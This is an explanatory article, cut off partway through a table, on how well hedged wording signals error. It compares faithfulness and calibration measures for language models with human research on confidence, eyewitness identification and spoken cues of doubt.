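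Users can move from one group to the other by asking a chatbot to hedge when it is unsure. The results suggest that this usually helps and has little downside. How much it helps depends on the model, and users can't easily tell whether theirs responds like Claude Sonnet 4 or like GPT-5.

### What a reader can infer from a hedge

An unprompted hedge is a good reason to check a model's answer. In Sadi and colleagues' study, hedged answers were wrong about 20 percentage points more often than answers overall. On an easier subject, though, most hedged answers can still be right. A reader should therefore compare a hedged answer with the model's other answers on the same subject, and should not read much into whether the hedge is "probably" or "I think".

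The absence of a hedge is much less informative. In the same study, it lowered the chance of error by only about 4 points, so a reader cannot assume that the model would have hedged if its answer were likely to be wrong. Asking for hedges makes an unhedged answer from a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 more reassuring, but GPT-5's unhedged answers on SimpleQA were little more reliable than its hedged ones even after the researchers asked it to hedge (AUROC 0.53).

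## The view that wording should match the model's own confidence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed judging a model's wording by how well it matches the model's internal confidence, rather than by whether its answers are true, as in the views discussed so far. They argue that a model can report its confidence even when it cannot determine whether an answer is true. In their view, a model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives.

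Supporters of this view object to matching wording to the facts partly because the model would have to recognise which of its claims are false, and models do this badly in the cases where a warning matters most. A model that could not tell its true claims from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, like the uniform hedger in the first section.

Requiring a model's wording to match the facts can also conflict with honesty. Suppose a model has learned a conspiracy theory from its training data and repeats it every time someone asks. To match the facts, it would have to express doubt, for example by saying "I think so, but I'm really not sure". That would misrepresent its internal state, because nothing in its behaviour suggests doubt.

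### Calculating faithfulness

To score a reply, Yona and colleagues had a second model, Gemini Ultra, pick out the claim and rate its decisiveness from 0 to 1. They estimated internal confidence by repeated sampling, with Gemini Ultra counting how many of 20 new answers contradicted the claim:

Internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

Only contradictions lower the figure. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" on some attempts and in "Honolulu, Hawaii" on others, its internal confidence stays at 100%. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores:

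Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Faithfulness is averaged over all the claims in a reply, though most replies in the tests made only one. The plain "Dar es Salaam" reply in the first section had a decisiveness of 0.95 and an internal confidence of 0.60, so its faithfulness is 1 − (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.65. The same answer, worded so that readers took it as 60% likely to be true, would score a perfect 1, even though it is wrong. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If the model had given the same answer all 20 times, its confidence would be 1, and the 60% wording would score only 0.60.

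A simple average of these scores can overstate the faithfulness of a model that never hedges. If decisiveness is always 1, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's internal confidence in it, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8 without expressing any doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten levels of internal confidence, find the average faithfulness at each level, and give the ten averages equal weight. This keeps the many high-confidence answers from dominating the score.

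### The 2024 results

Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. They left out ambiguous questions so that differences among a model's answers would reflect its uncertainty rather than unclear wording. All these models are now several generations old.

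When the prompt asked only for a one-sentence answer, no model hedged, and cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to answer less specifically when unsure made no real difference. Telling them to hedge when uncertain produced scores from 0.51 to 0.70, the highest from Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Adding four worked examples to that instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53.

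Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against internal confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt and found only a weak relationship. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others plainly even though their answers kept changing when the question was repeated.

The scores for prompted hedging also depend on how well the judge model rated the hedges. Yona and colleagues found that its ratings broadly agreed with people's. *MetaFaith* later tested the same scoring method on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.67 for the paper's own version. The weak correlation hardly affects the result for the plain prompt, where there were no hedges to misjudge.

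### What a cMFG of 0.5 means

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores internal confidence. They say a model would score 0.5 if it always answered decisively or if it chose its level of decisiveness at random. The arithmetic below checks this claim against the formula, using figures that do not come from any of the papers.

Because cMFG gives every level of confidence equal weight, we can treat internal confidence as spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a model always answers decisively, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence runs from 1 at the lowest confidence to 0 at the highest. The average gap is therefore 0.5, and the score is also 0.5.

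Now suppose that the model words every answer as a 50% guess. The gap is 0.5 at either end of the scale and zero in the middle, so it averages 0.25 and the model scores 0.75. More generally, for a model that words every answer at the same decisiveness *d*:

cMFG = 1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²] ÷ 2

| How the model words its answers | cMFG | Does decisiveness follow confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 100% | 0.50 | No |
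| At 0% or 100%, by coin toss | 0.50 | No |
| At a random level between 0% and 100% | 0.67 | No |
| Always at 80% | 0.66 | No |
| Always at 50% | 0.75 | No |
| Between 90% and 100%, rising steadily with confidence | 0.55 | Yes, in perfect order |
| Exactly at its internal confidence | 1.00 | Yes |

The baseline of 0.5 is therefore right for a model that always answers decisively, but not for uninformative wording in general. A model can reach any score from 0.5 to 0.75 by hedging more, even if it chooses which answers to hedge at random. If it words a random 40% of its answers as 50% guesses and states the rest with full confidence, it scores 0.6. If it hedges a random 80% in the same way, it scores 0.70, which equals the best score in the 2024 tests.

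Useful wording can also get a low score. The model in the sixth row always uses firmer words when it is more confident, so a reader who learned its habits could rank its answers perfectly by confidence. It scores only 0.55 because all its wording is too firm. Like calibration error, cMFG combines how firm the wording is overall with how well it separates more confident answers from less confident ones. Researchers also need to report the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across individual answers.

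*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the claim about the baseline, describing 0.5 as the score for wording that has no correlation with confidence and 0 as the score for wording that inverts it. But by the same arithmetic, a model that inverted its confidence, expressing 90% when it had 10% and so on across the scale, would also score 0.5. The lowest possible score is about 0.25 if the model's answers cover every level of confidence.

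### Prompts that tell a model to examine its confidence

The *MetaFaith* study covered 16 models and ten question sets, including maths, science and common sense. Without a request to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The prompts' exact wording made little difference.

Some individual scores fell well below 0.25. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on a test of hallucination detection. No wording could produce that score if the answers covered the whole range of confidence, so some confidence levels probably had few or no answers.

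The researchers then developed three types of prompt based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The first instructed the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. The second described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty, and the third added examples of hedging language to that description. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten versions of each type to check that the results did not depend on one phrasing.

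The third type worked best, raising average cMFG by up to 0.30 over the plain prompt. The largest relative gain was 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a basic hedging prompt 83% of the time.

The researchers also tested a prompt that kept the hedging examples but removed the description of the model's self-awareness. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the basic hedging prompt, about 0.69 with the examples and 0.75 with the full prompt. The prompt without the description therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.53 to about 0.69 and then to about 0.73.

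GPT-4o mini's final score of 0.75 was the highest in this comparison, but a model would get the same score by wording every answer as a 50% guess. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini did this, and neither do the human preferences, since people may prefer hedged replies regardless of which answers are hedged.

The study reports correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence for the simpler prompts, but for 14 of the 16 models they were too weak to distinguish from chance. However, these correlations compare averages for whole question sets, so a model could match its wording to its confidence within each set even if the averages showed no pattern.

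Newer models have not clearly done better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) gave the MetaFaith prompts to three of them. GPT-5 averaged 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The prompts also slightly lowered the accuracy of two open models, from 55% to 51% for Qwen3-8B and from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B.

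Those scores use a revised measure, cMFG*, which averages faithfulness only over the range of confidence that a model shows. This avoids the problem of empty levels but makes uninformative wording harder to detect. If a model's confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1, it can score 0.9 by wording every answer as 80% likely, and 0.8 by never hedging. A score of 0.7 or 0.8 on the revised measure therefore does not prove that a model's wording follows its confidence, and a separate correlation is still needed.

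### Whether models use hedges consistently on their own terms

All these scores are based on the assumption that a model's phrases mean what people take them to mean. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 90%. People would misread the word, but someone who knew how the model used it could still interpret it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 question sets.

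They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence, and only when uncertain. For each marker, they then calculated:

Marker internal confidence = average internal confidence of the sentences containing the marker

This measure is how consistently the model gives the answers that contain a phrase, whereas accuracy per marker, discussed in the previous section, is how often those answers are right. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker and left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times.

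Markers kept their meaning fairly well within a question set. When Liu and Cohan used a marker's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. With sentences from a different set, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The stable rankings mentioned in the previous section depended largely on the unhedged answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings on different question sets was 0.86, where 1 means the same order every time. Without the unhedged answers, the correlation fell to 0.39. The drop was larger for Qwen3-32B, from 0.88 to 0.27, but Qwen3-1.7B stayed at about 0.78.

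Including unhedged answers can raise the correlation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's internal confidence on history questions averages 95% for plain answers, 80% for those with "probably" and 75% for those with "I think". On science questions, the averages are 90%, 65% and 70%. The order of the two hedges is reversed, but the rank correlation between the subjects is still 0.5 because plain answers rank first in both. Without the plain answers, the correlation is −1.

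Average internal confidence was also similar across markers. Within a question set, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, even though confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. This fits the previous section's conclusion that whether a model hedges is a better signal than which hedge it uses.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four of the models, and it brought the markers closer together in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 22% to 15%. This would be expected if such prompts make models hedge more without making their choice of hedges more precise, and it is another reason to doubt that a higher cMFG means better tracking.

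### Different estimates of internal confidence

Measurements of faithfulness also depend on how researchers estimate a model's internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One used the model's activations and token probabilities, another used token probabilities alone, and the third had the model rewrite a reasoning step ten times from the same starting point and counted how many versions agreed with the original.

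The methods gave different results for the same text. The table shows the averages for the model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the reasoning steps | 0.55 |
| Internal confidence, from activations and token probabilities | 0.82 |
| Internal confidence, from token probabilities alone | 0.61 |
| Internal confidence, from repeated sampling | 0.70 |
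| Share of final answers that were right | 0.11 |

The model's wording was much too cautious by the first estimate and close to right on average by the second, yet the model got only 11% of the questions right. These figures are not strictly comparable, because accuracy refers to final answers and decisiveness to the steps leading up to them. Still, a reader who judged the answers by the tone of the reasoning would have expected far more of them to be right.

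Part of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices of scale. The method that uses token probabilities alone produces a number with no fixed upper limit, and Gani and colleagues turned it into a confidence score by dividing by 8 and capping the result at 1. Dividing by 10 would have lowered most of the scores and changed the model's measured faithfulness, even though its text stayed the same. A correlation depends much less on such choices, since rescaling keeps the answers in the same order except where scores reach the cap.

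Gani and colleagues also found that prompts that had raised faithfulness in ordinary models mostly failed to do so in reasoning models, and that training a model to reason did not by itself make it more faithful.

### The case for faithful wording

In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues give a practical argument for faithful wording. Developers can make models more accurate by teaching them more facts, but the models will still make mistakes on questions beyond what they know. If a model can only answer or abstain, it has to withhold many correct answers to avoid those mistakes.

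They simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has confidence scores about as informative as those in published studies. To cut its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Hedging can avoid this loss. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. Stating all 100 plainly would mislead people 40 times. If the model gives all 100 with a suitable hedge, users get the 60 correct answers and know to check all 100.

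Yona and colleagues propose using "hallucination" only for errors stated with confidence. They would treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a suspicion, not because she is always right.

Proponents of this view also argue that matching wording to confidence is more achievable than eliminating errors. A model may lack the information about the world needed to determine whether an answer is true, but wording the answer faithfully requires only information about the model itself, which its computations contain in principle. A firm answer would then indicate that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, while a hedged answer would indicate that it might well give a different one.

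Yona and colleagues argue that a model can hedge selectively, for example by flagging one uncertain date in a long answer. This is their reply to the objection that people may prefer decisive answers and would find constant hedging tiresome. They are more concerned that a model might learn to imitate faithful wording by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Such a rule could produce a good cMFG and even a good correlation, because models tend to be less confident about obscure people, but it would fail when the model was confident about an obscure person.

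The example of the 100 answers assumes that the model is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. Faithful wording does not guarantee this. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same hedges would still match the model's confidence but would badly overstate its accuracy.

The *MetaFaith* results give some reason for caution about this view, because wording tended to score as more faithful where internal confidence was a poorer guide to the truth. For each of the 16 models, question sets and prompts with a higher cMFG tended to have a worse Brier score for internal confidence, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.66. Question difficulty may explain much of this, since hard questions tend to worsen the Brier score and also spread a model's confidence over more levels, which affects cMFG.

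### Consistent errors

Firm wording can be faithful and still mislead the user if a model gives the same false answer every time. The conspiracy theory that Yona and colleagues used to argue against calibration is an example. They acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a confident error is still a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one".

The table compares two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions with perfect faithfulness. Both give the same answer every time to 70 of the questions and state it firmly. Their answers to the other 30 vary, and they hedge those answers to exactly the right degree. The second model has learned more falsehoods.

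| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answers | 55 right, 15 wrong | 35 right, 35 wrong |
| Hedged answers | 12 right, 18 wrong | 12 right, 18 wrong |
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confident error rate | 21% | 50% |
| Unhedged share of errors | 45% | 66% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The first model's wording helps readers find its errors, while the second model's wording is barely better than chance. No measure of faithfulness can distinguish the two models, because none depends on whether the answers are true.

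Yona and colleagues subtract internal confidence from decisiveness as if the two measured the same thing. Decisiveness concerns whether a claim is true, while internal confidence, as they estimate it, concerns only whether the model would contradict itself. A reader who wants to know whether "It's definitely Dar es Salaam" is correct therefore learns only that the model would repeat the answer.

Yona and colleagues would answer that such a model is wrong but does not misreport its confidence. If its internal states don't distinguish the falsehood from facts it has learned, no rule about wording could make it hedge in the right place, and the only remedy is to teach it the correct answer. How often this defence applies depends on how often models' internal states contain signs of their errors. Even when it applies, the user has still received a false answer with no warning.

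## How well people's confidence and phrasing track their accuracy

We need to know how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy before we can judge whether models do worse. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people how sure they are of an answer or a memory. Fewer studies examine how people phrase and deliver answers when nobody has asked how sure they are.

### General knowledge

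In a typical experiment, people answer a question such as "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" and then give the probability that their answer is right. This example comes from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, one of many such studies from around 1980. The probabilities run from 50% to 100%, because a guess between two options has a 50% chance of being right. Researchers then compare these probabilities with the share of answers that were right (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). A graph of accuracy at each level of confidence is called a calibration curve.

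*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the research up to 1980. An abstract of the review, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), lists the main findings. Weather forecasters, who usually had several years of practice at giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. On most other tasks, people overestimated how much they knew, and the overestimate grew as the task got harder. On very easy questions, people often underestimate their accuracy. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

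The table uses invented figures to show the usual shape of the curves for someone who answers 1,000 hard questions and 1,000 easy ones.

| Stated confidence | Hard: answers | Hard: share right | Easy: answers | Easy: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50% | 50 | 60% |
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 50 | 72% |
| 70% | 150 | 58% | 100 | 82% |
| 80% | 150 | 62% | 200 | 90% |
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 250 | 94% |
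| 100% | 100 | 80% | 350 | 98% |
| Average | | 59% | | 91% |

This person's average confidence is 68.5% on the hard questions, nearly 10 points above their accuracy, and 86% on the easy ones, about 5 points below their accuracy. Accuracy rises with confidence on both sets, so the confidence ratings help separate right answers from wrong ones. But on the hard set, accuracy rises only 30 points while confidence rises 50. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this as people acting as though they could make finer distinctions in their uncertainty than they can.

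In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), training improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Shortening the training to three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so a group average can hide large differences between people.

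### Whether the choice of questions creates overconfidence

In the 1990s, psychologists including Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that much of this pattern came from how researchers chose their questions. Suppose someone is asked which of two German cities is larger and picks the one with a team in the top football division. If this clue points to the larger city in 80% of the pairs where it applies, the person should be 80% confident. A researcher who draws such pairs at random will find a person with that confidence perfectly calibrated.

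But quiz writers like surprising questions. If they choose pairs for which the clue works only half the time, the same person will still report 80% confidence and look overconfident by 30 points. If they choose obvious pairs for which the clue works 95% of the time, the person will look underconfident by 15 points. The hard-easy effect therefore appears even though the person judged every pair in the same way.

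Chance adds to the effect. Researchers often call a set of questions hard because participants got many of them wrong, and such a set tends to include questions that happened to mislead those participants.

When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people about randomly drawn pairs of cities, overconfidence largely disappeared, though the same people were overconfident on ordinary general knowledge questions. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied with a study that used randomly drawn pairs of American states. Their participants were still overconfident, most of all on subjects they knew little about. The choice of questions therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the overconfidence in quiz-style studies.

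### Eyewitnesses and the courts

Researchers have studied whether an eyewitness who feels sure is likely to have picked out the right person. American courts increasingly doubt this. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70% of them. In 2012, the Connecticut Supreme Court said courts now accept that there is "at best a weak correlation" between a witness's confidence and accuracy.

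Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the courts have drawn the wrong conclusion about confidence from cases of mistaken identification. The witnesses in these cases were confident at trial, but most had been unsure when they first picked out the suspect.

Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of police photographs before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that supported her choice, and at his trial in 1985 she confidently identified him as the man who had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she chose his photograph, although she had hedged at the time.

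Wixted and Wells limit their claim to a witness's first identification under what they call pristine conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect, and the others, called fillers, are people known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be present.
- The officer running the line-up does not know which person is the suspect.
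- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately.

They conclude that in these conditions adults' confidence is strongly related to accuracy, and that highly confident identifications of a suspect are "remarkably accurate". KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported similar results from 348 real photo line-ups that Houston police ran in 2013, where witnesses who were more confident in their first identification were more accurate. Unlike laboratory studies, field studies often lack independent proof that a suspect is guilty, though the police know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong.

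### How the link breaks

A flawed line-up can make a witness's confidence a poor guide to accuracy. A line-up of only suspects is like a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer, since anyone the witness picks may face charges. Thompson first picked Cotton from such a line-up. Fillers who look nothing like the offender also make witnesses more confident when they choose an innocent person who does resemble him.

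Police sometimes suspect an innocent person because he resembles the culprit. Michael McAlister became a suspect in a sexual assault because he looked like a sketch based on the victim's description. He also looked strikingly like the real attacker, and he spent 29 years in prison. Wixted and Wells recommend that when police find a suspect through a sketch or surveillance image, they choose lineup fillers who also resemble the sketch or image.

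Officers can raise a witness's confidence without meaning to. In an experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), volunteers ran line-ups that never included the culprit. The researchers led some of them to believe the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose line-up was run by someone with no such belief. All the volunteers said they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none.

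Open feedback, such as "Good, you identified the suspect", raised the reported confidence of witnesses who had chosen the wrong person by about one standard deviation. It raised the confidence of correct witnesses less, which made confidence a less reliable sign of a correct identification. The studies asked witnesses how confident they had been before the comment, so the comment had changed their memory of their own doubt, and a court cannot correct for this by asking a witness to recall how sure she was at first.

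Wixted and Wells argue that an eyewitness's low-confidence identification carries a high risk of error however the police ran the line-up, while a high-confidence one should be trusted only if they ran it well.

### Why studies of eyewitnesses seemed to disagree

Early studies of eyewitnesses reported correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2. In 1995, Sporer and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone out of a lineup. Only these witnesses go on to testify against the person they chose, so the higher figure is more relevant in court.

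Confidence can be perfectly calibrated even when its correlation with accuracy is low, as Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996. Suppose half of one group of 100 witnesses are 70% confident and half are 80% confident, while a second group of 100 is split between 50% and 100% confidence. If both groups are perfectly calibrated, 75 witnesses in each are right. The correlation is lower in the first group because confidence varies less.

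| Group | Right answers at each level | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or 80% confident | 35 of 50 and 40 of 50 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 50% or 100% confident | 25 of 50 and 50 of 50 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

A juror can take a witness's stated confidence at face value in either group, so Wixted and Wells prefer to calculate how often witnesses at each level of confidence are right. The low correlation in the first group is still valid, because it reflects how poorly confidence separates the witnesses who are right from those who are wrong.

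The treatment of fillers makes an even larger difference. Suppose researchers show 500 witnesses a six-person line-up that includes the culprit and another 500 a line-up of six innocent people. Among witnesses who are at least 90% confident, 90 pick the culprit, 6 pick a filler from the same line-up, and 24 pick someone from the line-up without him. The usual calibration formula counts every wrong choice:

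Accuracy of all choices = 90 ÷ (90 + 6 + 24) = 75%

A witness who picks a filler sends nobody to prison, however, because the police already know that the filler is innocent. The danger is that she picks an innocent suspect. If the line-up is fair, each of the six people should attract about a sixth of the 24 mistaken choices, so about four would fall on the suspect:

Accuracy of suspect identifications = 90 ÷ (90 + 24 ÷ 6) = 96%

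The results from the same witnesses therefore support both the claim that a quarter of highly confident people are wrong and the claim that highly confident identifications of a suspect are almost always right. In a court brief, the American Psychological Association cited a study in which as many as 40% of witnesses who picked someone out were mistaken despite saying they were 90% to 100% confident. For a jury, the more useful figure is the share of confident suspect identifications that were wrong.

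The 96% figure depends on the assumptions that the line-up is fair and that the culprit is in half of all line-ups. The table shows the result of changing each assumption while keeping the witnesses' other choices the same.

| Line-up | Culprit in half of line-ups | Culprit in one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 96% | 85% |
| Innocent suspect attracts half of all mistaken choices | 88% | 65% |

Police who put people in line-ups on weak evidence will therefore get less reliable identifications, even from confident witnesses and with a fair procedure.

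### What the critics reply

Loftus and Greenspan (2017) credit Wixted and Wells with drawing attention to important new findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, it is hard to know what to conclude in the many cases where conditions are not pristine. In 2001, no American jurisdiction kept the officer running the line-up from knowing who the suspect was. By 2017, several states required this safeguard, but many police forces still did not follow all five recommendations.

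Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, use Wixted and Wells's own analyses to point out that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are poor. Jurors may therefore learn more from hearing how confident a witness was at first than whether the police followed every recommendation.

These positions can be reconciled, because poor conditions can severely damage calibration while leaving some discrimination. In an unfair line-up, confident witnesses may still be right more often than doubtful ones, as Mickes and colleagues argue, but confident identifications that are right only 65% of the time are a poor basis for a conviction.

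Most of this research measures confidence with ratings on a scale, whereas Thompson expressed her doubt in her own words. Experts once recommended recording witnesses' own words but now recommend scales. Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, note this inconsistency and say that little research has compared the two methods.

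### Pauses, intonation and hedges in speech

Smith and Clark (1993) studied how people sound when they are unsure of an answer. They asked people 40 factual questions in conversation, then had them rate how likely they were to recognise each correct answer in a list. Psychologists call this rating a feeling of knowing. The participants then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions.

When people had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly, ended more often on a rising tone, and used more fillers such as "uh" and "um" and more hedges such as "I guess". But when they gave replies such as "I don't know", they took longer if they felt they might know the answer.

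Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, used the same method with 20 Dutch adults and 21 children aged seven or eight. They filmed the participants from behind a screen, so that participants could not pick up hints from the questioner's face. Separate coders, who did not know the ratings, marked which cues appeared in each reply. The table gives the average feeling of knowing for answers with and without each cue, on a scale from 0 to 1.

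| Cue | Adults, with cue | Adults, without | Children, with cue | Children, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Filler ("uh", "um") | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| High final tone | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Marked facial expression | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The differences for smiles and for children's fillers were small enough to be due to chance. Among adults, the number of cues in an answer correlated negatively with the feeling of knowing (−0.41). When they gave no answer, the correlation was positive (0.69), so a long "um" before "I don't know" suggested that the speaker might know after all.

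Feeling of knowing was in turn a good guide to accuracy. Adults' ratings averaged 0.94 for questions they had answered correctly, 0.70 for those answered wrongly and 0.43 for those not answered. Together, these results imply that hesitant answers are wrong more often than fluent ones, but the evidence is indirect because Krahmer and Swerts do not report the error rate for answers with each cue. Participants also gave their ratings after the interview, and rated whether they would recognise the correct answer rather than whether their own answer was right.

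There is less evidence about wording. Krahmer and Swerts did not code hedges. *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003), an earlier paper on the adult recordings, found that adults used more words when they were less sure (the correlation between answer length and feeling of knowing was −0.34). The extra words can include hedges, but also comments such as "Isn't that...?" A written answer lacks the pauses, tone and facial expressions that provide most of the information in these studies.

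### Whether listeners notice

Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's experiment and then played some of the recordings to other people, who estimated how sure each speaker was. Listeners took a slow answer or a rising tone as a sign of doubt. They also correctly treated a long pause before "I don't know" as a sign that the speaker might know the answer.

Krahmer and Swerts tested this with video. They picked 15 answers that adults had given with a strong feeling of knowing and 15 given with a weak one. They left out answers that repeated the question, so judges had to rely mostly on how the speaker behaved. Twenty adults gave the confident speakers an average certainty rating of 0.79 and the doubtful ones 0.32. When 20 other adults judged child speakers, the averages were 0.70 and 0.44. When children judged adult speakers, they were 0.66 and 0.47. People therefore seem to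 get better with age at both expressing doubt and recognising it in others.

The gap of 0.47 between the adults' ratings is large, but the researchers had chosen each speaker's most and least confident answers. Listeners would probably find it harder to rank the many answers in between. In the earlier study, Swerts and colleagues showed that judges could tell confident speakers from doubtful ones from the sound or the picture alone, and did better with both.

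### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

Koriat (1995), in *Our knowledge of our own knowledge*, argues that people infer what they know from how much comes to mind and how easily. He contrasts this with a common explanation he calls the trace-access view, in which people can check directly whether an answer is stored in memory. In Krahmer and Swerts's study, adults had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions they had answered wrongly (0.70) than for those they had left unanswered (0.43). This fits Koriat's account, since having something come to mind made them more confident even when it was wrong.

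How easily an answer comes to mind, or its fluency, is usually a sensible clue to whether it is right, because people tend to meet correct answers more often than wrong ones. Fluency misleads people when a wrong answer has become familiar. In Kelley and Lindsay (1993), people who saw plausible wrong answers before a general knowledge test gave those answers more often, faster and with more confidence. Wixted and Wells suggest that witnesses preparing for cross-examination become more confident for the same reason. Rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid and easier to retrieve, whether or not it is accurate.

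People also seem to think too little about reasons they might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down reasons for or against their chosen answers. Writing reasons against an answer made their confidence more realistic, while writing reasons in favour did not, presumably because people had already thought of those.

Koriat later developed a fuller explanation, the self-consistency model. In this model, a person choosing between two answers thinks of several considerations, each supporting one answer or the other. The person picks the answer that most of the considerations support, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree.

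People's confidence can track their accuracy even when they can't check their answers, if they are more confident when the considerations that come to mind agree. Suppose three considerations come to mind, and each independently has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer. All three will favour the right answer 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and the wrong one 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so when they all agree, the answer is right 93% of the time (34.3 ÷ 37). When they split two to one, the majority answer is right 70% of the time.

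### Why people show their doubt

A speaker's doubt helps a listener only if the speaker expresses it. Smith and Clark give two reasons for doing so. A plain answer would wrongly imply that the speaker is certain, and expressing doubt makes her look less foolish if she turns out to be wrong.

Tenney and colleagues (2007) tested whether listeners lose trust in speakers who are confident but wrong. Participants judged witnesses who differed in how confident they were about particular details. At first, participants found a witness who was confident about everything more believable. After learning that both witnesses had got a detail wrong, they put more trust in the one who had been unsure about that detail. A speaker who expects others to discover her mistakes therefore has a reason to save firm wording for what she knows well.

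This incentive depends on someone checking whether the speaker is right. Otherwise, a speaker who sounds sure of everything keeps the initial advantage that Tenney and colleagues found. Speakers also have some control over signs of doubt. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that "uh" and "um" are words people use to tell listeners about a problem in speaking, rather than involuntary noises. If so, someone who wants to seem certain can try to leave them out.

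### Confident errors that people share

The self-consistency model also predicts when people will be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. One example is the question of whether the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma or Dar es Salaam. Many people will have heard more about Dar es Salaam, the larger city, so most of what comes to mind may favour it. Suppose each consideration has only a 30% chance of favouring Dodoma.

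| How the considerations fall | Ordinary question: share right | Misleading question: share right |
|---|---|---|
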